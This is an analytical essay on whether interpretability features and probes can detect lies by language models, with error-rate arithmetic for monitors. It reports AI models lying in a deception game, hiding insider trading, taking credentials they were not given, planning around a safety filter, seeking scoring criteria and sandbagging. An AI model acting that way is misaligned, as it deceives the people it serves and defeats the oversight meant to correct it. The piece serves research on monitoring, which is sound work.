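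All 38 models tested lied at least once. The number of runs per model varied from 2 to 30, and Grok 3 lied in only two of its ten runs. The prompt includes an instruction to play ruthlessly to win, so the game doesn't measure how often models lie without such an instruction, as the paper acknowledges.

The researchers then looked inside Gemma 2 with Gemma Scope, a public set of SAEs from Google. They found candidate features by searching the automatic labels for words such as "deception" and "falsehood". Four were silent in most of the lies:

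- "deception and betrayal"
- "falsehoods in political speech"
- "deception and manipulation"
- "misinformation in news contexts"

A fifth feature, "secrecy in interactions", fired reliably. The researchers saw the same pattern on selected examples from an earlier study, in which GPT-4 played a stock trader and hid its insider trading from its managers. GPT-4 wrote those lies, and Gemma only processed them as input.

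### How much the dormant features prove

The result is a good reason not to treat inactivity in these four features as a sign of honesty. The paper gives no counts, so it is hard to say more. If a feature had been inactive on all ten of ten unrelated lies, its sensitivity could still be as high as 26%. At that upper limit, inactivity would lower the estimated probability of a lie from 10% to 7.6%. The runs also share nearly the same prompt, so ten of them provide less evidence than ten separate tests.

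Some of the labels may accurately describe the text that activates their features. A feature for "misinformation in news contexts" has no obvious reason to fire when a player lies about a team. It is harder to explain why the "deception and manipulation" feature didn't fire, because the game's prompt discusses deception and misleading other players. A feature that responds to writing about deception should have fired somewhere in that prompt. The paper doesn't say whether the researchers measured activity on the prompt, the reply or both. An appendix describes two of the dormant features as "consistently flagged", though this may refer only to the search for labels.

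DeLeeuw and colleagues report no feature activity for honest runs. Without it, we can still assess the sensitivity of the features that stayed silent, but we can't tell whether the active one, "secrecy in interactions", indicates lying. Every player in the game has a secret role, so that feature might fire just as reliably when the model tells the truth. A simple control would keep the transcript but assign the model to the Liberal majority, so that "I am a Liberal" would be true and the words of the reply could stay the same.

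A LessWrong post, *43 sae features differentiate concealment from confession*, comes closer to a matched comparison. It uses 3,573 pairs of replies and averages each feature's activity over each reply. The two replies in a pair answer the same prompt, but one conceals a hidden objective and the other admits it. This rules out differences between prompts but not differences in wording, since a confession has to mention the objective. The replies also come from an existing dataset, so the model is processing supplied text and may not be concealing anything itself.

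The same weakness affects the more positive half of *The Secret Agenda*. The researchers gave Llama 70B 149 prompts about insider trading and sorted the replies into those that made the trade, those that found a trade without making it, and refusals. They compared SAE activity across the replies without relying on labels. A two-dimensional map of the activity clearly separated replies that made the trade from refusals, both for this model's SAE and for one from a smaller Llama model.

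The features that differed most in the smaller SAE had labels such as "Financial trading transactions" and "Trade execution code patterns". Only the replies that make a trade contain an order, so the SAE could separate them from refusals without representing deception or ethics. Making an illegal trade also isn't a lie unless the model hides it. With 65,000 features and 149 prompts, some features will differ between the groups by chance. The paper reports no error rates on new prompts, so an auditor can't yet use the maps as a detector.

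### What an intervention has to show

Even a feature that detects a concept perfectly might have no influence on the model's behaviour. For example, a feature could fire on the words of a lie that other parts of the model had already produced, and switching it off would then change nothing. In the audit of GPT-2 XL described earlier, neurons chosen for their explanations usually affected the model's answers no more than random neurons did. A claim that a feature controls behaviour therefore needs a steering experiment, in which researchers change the feature.

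According to Mechanistic Validity's *Case Study*, a web page that grades the evidence for SAE features, such an experiment should show that switching the feature off reduces the behaviour, turning it up produces the behaviour, and neither change affects unrelated abilities. The page says researchers rarely check the last of these. It also warns that steering often sets a feature to five or ten times its usual activity, where the effects may not reflect how the model normally works.

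Goel, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) report in *Circuits Updates* that Claude 3.5 Haiku answered all 129 two-choice questions in a test correctly. When each question came with a statement of harmful intent, accuracy fell to 48.1%, about what guessing would give. Turning down a single "refusal" feature brought accuracy back up to 93%. This is direct evidence that the feature helps cause the wrong answers, which measuring its activity alone could not have provided. The researchers present the result as preliminary, and it covers one narrow behaviour in one model.

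DeLeeuw and colleagues tried something similar with over 100 features of Llama 3.3 70B, using an SAE from the interpretability company Goodfire. They replaced the game's political teams with snails and slugs, then set features related to deception to their minimum and maximum. Turning down a single deception feature never stopped the model from lying. Turning down features for bananas did stop it from mentioning bananas, so the method worked for at least some topics.

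The appendix lists three exceptions. Turning down three features together occasionally prevented lying but made the replies much less coherent. Turning up "Articles and linking words in formal declarations" produced guilty admissions that read like public apologies. Turning up "People falling for deception or trickery" could make the model lie in response to prompts it otherwise answered honestly. The last result suggests that this feature has some causal connection to lying, although its label describes the people being deceived.

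The steering failures are weaker evidence than the number of features suggests. Turning down a feature that is already inactive should do little, so if Llama's deception features were inactive during the game, as Gemma's were, the steering result mostly repeats that finding. Nobody measured both feature activity and the effect of steering in the same model. The paper also doesn't give the number of runs per feature. With one run each, a feature whose removal halved the rate of lying would still appear to fail half the time.

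Steering can also have effects you wouldn't predict from a feature's label. Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview (its report on the model's abilities and risks) describes a transcript in which the model searched a computer's memory for login credentials it hadn't been given. Turning down a feature for "unsafe and risky code" reduced this behaviour, and the model went about the task by ordinary means. Turning the feature up also reduced it, because the model more often flagged the task as unsafe and refused. In some other settings, a moderate increase made misconduct more likely and a larger one made it less likely. Anthropic attributes this to the feature representing both the act and disapproval of it. A team that tested only one strength in one direction could easily draw the wrong conclusion.

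### Detectors tested on actual lies

Researchers can avoid feature labels altogether by training a detector on examples of lies and honest statements, then measuring its errors on new examples. For *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, a project with Anthropic, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) collected about 200,000 labeled examples from eight families of models in 12 settings. An answer given under pressure counted as a lie only if it contradicted what the model said when asked neutrally. GPT-5 then reviewed the candidates.

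Researchers trained Gemma 3 models to answer whether they had lied. On the kinds of lie used in training, the area under the ROC curve rose from 0.60 to 0.95. On other kinds it reached only 0.70 to 0.75, barely better than asking the model before this training. Detectors trained on other lies almost never recognised sandbagging, in which a model hides an ability. The researchers conclude that the detectors learned the surface form of each setting. Simply prompting a much larger model, Qwen3-235B, gave areas of 0.98 to 0.99.

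The reference labels were somewhat unreliable even in this careful study. GPT-5 changed about 25% of the original labels when it reviewed them. Its labels matched a human annotator's on 60% to 100% of examples, depending on the kind of lie, with at most ten examples of each kind. An auditor measuring how often a feature misses lies has the same problem, because someone first has to decide which statements were lies.

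Hopkins and colleagues report only ROC areas, which don't give a likelihood ratio. The areas can be roughly converted to likelihood ratios if the detector's ratings of lies and of truths follow bell curves of equal width. At a false positive rate of 1%, a detector with an area of 0.95 would then catch 50% of lies, and one with an area of 0.75 would catch 8.5%.

Real detectors can do much worse than this conversion suggests. *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark of deception by AI agents that use tools, tested linear probes, which sum a model's internal values using learned weights. One trained to detect falsification had an ROC area of 0.979. With the threshold set for a 2% false positive rate on neutral turns, it caught 56.8% of the deceptive runs, and at 1% it caught 18.9%. Under the bell-curve assumption, those rates would have been 79% and 71%. A second detector, which also covered concealment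 and equivocation, had an area of 0.943 and caught 35.9% at the 2% setting.

The 56.8% detection rate is per run, while the 2% false positive rate is per turn, so dividing them to get 28 does not give a valid likelihood ratio. If one alarm is enough to flag a run, an honest run of 20 turns would have a 33% chance of a false alarm, assuming the turns are independent, and the likelihood ratio would be only 1.7. Neutral turns are also an easy test, like random passages where the feature is inactive in a test of an explanation. Honest turns about falsified records would be a harder test.

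Gemini produced the runs, but the researchers replayed them through a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and applied the probe to that model's internal values. The probe therefore can't have detected anything present only inside Gemini. The method can be used on models whose internals are secret, but it is closer to automated transcript reading than to a test of what the deceiving model represents.

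One detector may not be enough for every type of deception. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) compared 2,000 probes and found that the best single probe raised the area under the ROC curve by 0.032 over the baseline, while matching a probe to each type of deception raised it by 0.108. The larger figure is optimistic because the researchers chose the matches after seeing the results, though their experiments on synthetic data suggest that choosing in advance can also work. An auditor should therefore report sensitivity separately for each type of deception.

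### Labeled features in system cards

Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview shows how a developer uses labeled features. Anthropic chose features for concepts such as deception, reward hacking and unsafe behaviour by comparing activity on pairs of contrasting texts. It periodically sampled transcripts from the model's training and recorded each feature's highest activation. It flagged a transcript if a feature's highest activation was in the top 1% relative to a calibration set. Claude then sorted the flagged transcripts into groups, and staff read the most worrying ones.

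If the calibration set contains no misconduct and resembles the training transcripts, each feature has a false positive rate of 1%. Even a feature that catches all misconduct would then have a likelihood ratio of only 100, so a flag could raise the probability of misconduct from one in 1,000 to at most 9%. Monitoring more features produces more false alarms. With 20 features whose false alarms are independent, 18% of innocent transcripts would trigger at least one.

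The sorting step removes groups in which a feature fired for uninteresting reasons, for example because the model was reading about deception or writing fiction about it. This precaution is sensible and confirms that these features respond to text about a concept as well as to the model's conduct. The card's description of the method includes no sensitivity figure. It presents the flagged transcripts as case studies and as evidence that the approach can be useful, and the method can support that claim.

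In one case, a "strategic manipulation" feature fired while the model searched a file system for the criteria that would determine its score. Staff could confirm the search from the transcript, but the feature's label alone doesn't establish the further claim that the model was being manipulative.

In another case, a safety filter stopped the model from adding a dangerous setting to a script. The model then planned a way around the filter, and features for secrecy and policy violations activated. A second tool, which turns internal activity into sentences, suggested that the model regarded its workaround as legitimate. Anthropic concluded that the features tracked the evasion and didn't show that the model thought the evasion was wrong.

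The summary of Anthropic's later *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) says that monitoring found no sandbagging or long-horizon strategic deception. This claim is based on the absence of alarms, so the same arithmetic applies, although the summary doesn't attribute the finding to labeled features. The summary gives no miss rate for the monitoring. It also says that Mythos 5.1 is among the most capable models Anthropic has tested at completing covert side tasks without detection. Anthropic treats this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor, which would make the lack of findings less reassuring.

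The company's interpretability team has since moved further towards monitoring. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explains that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so anyone reading only the written reasoning may miss more. Lindsey says this makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that examine internal activity. Evaluation matters because a monitor with a sensitivity of 57% or 19%, like the falsification probe, can add to other safeguards but would miss too much to replace them.

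### Labels as leads

A label can be useful for finding lies even when it is too weak as evidence to support an accusation. Suppose that one in 1,000 of a million conversations contains a lie by the model, and that a feature has a sensitivity of 61.5% and a false positive rate of 5%. The feature would flag about 50,600 conversations, of which 615 contain a lie. A reviewer would read 82 flagged conversations on average for each lie found, compared with 1,000 if they picked conversations at random. The likelihood ratio of 12 therefore makes the search 12 times more efficient.

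Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, defends this kind of use in *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI* (2025). He argues that interpretability methods make errors, have no ground truth to check against and struggle to prove that deception is absent. A sufficiently intelligent system could also get around methods that examine only its outputs. Nanda therefore recommends a portfolio of imperfect tools.

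A portfolio helps most when its tools make different mistakes. Two independent alarms, each with a likelihood ratio of 12, would raise a probability of one in 1,000 to about 13%. If both tools use the same internal activity, they may raise the same false alarm, and the second could add almost nothing. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 that used sentences generated from internal activity. The sentences suggested that the model sometimes believed it was being tested without saying so. The researchers then checked their findings with other methods, including changes to the prompt, which are particularly useful because they test the model's behaviour directly.

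Using labels as leads for human review still has two risks. Reviewers who read only flagged conversations will never see the 385 lies that the feature misses in the example. And a reviewer who knows that a "strategic manipulation" feature fired may see manipulation in an ordinary file search. Mixing in unflagged conversations, including some with known lies, and hiding which ones were flagged would reduce both risks.

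Researchers can also test whether labels are good leads without measuring each one's accuracy. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, argues for judging the field's progress by empirical feedback on concrete problems. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran a test of this kind, in which AI agents investigated a model that researchers had deliberately made misaligned. Agents with the generated explanations did better than those without, which is good evidence that imperfect explanations can speed up an investigation. The test doesn't give a miss rate for problems that nobody planted, and an auditor would need that rate before saying that a model has no such problems.
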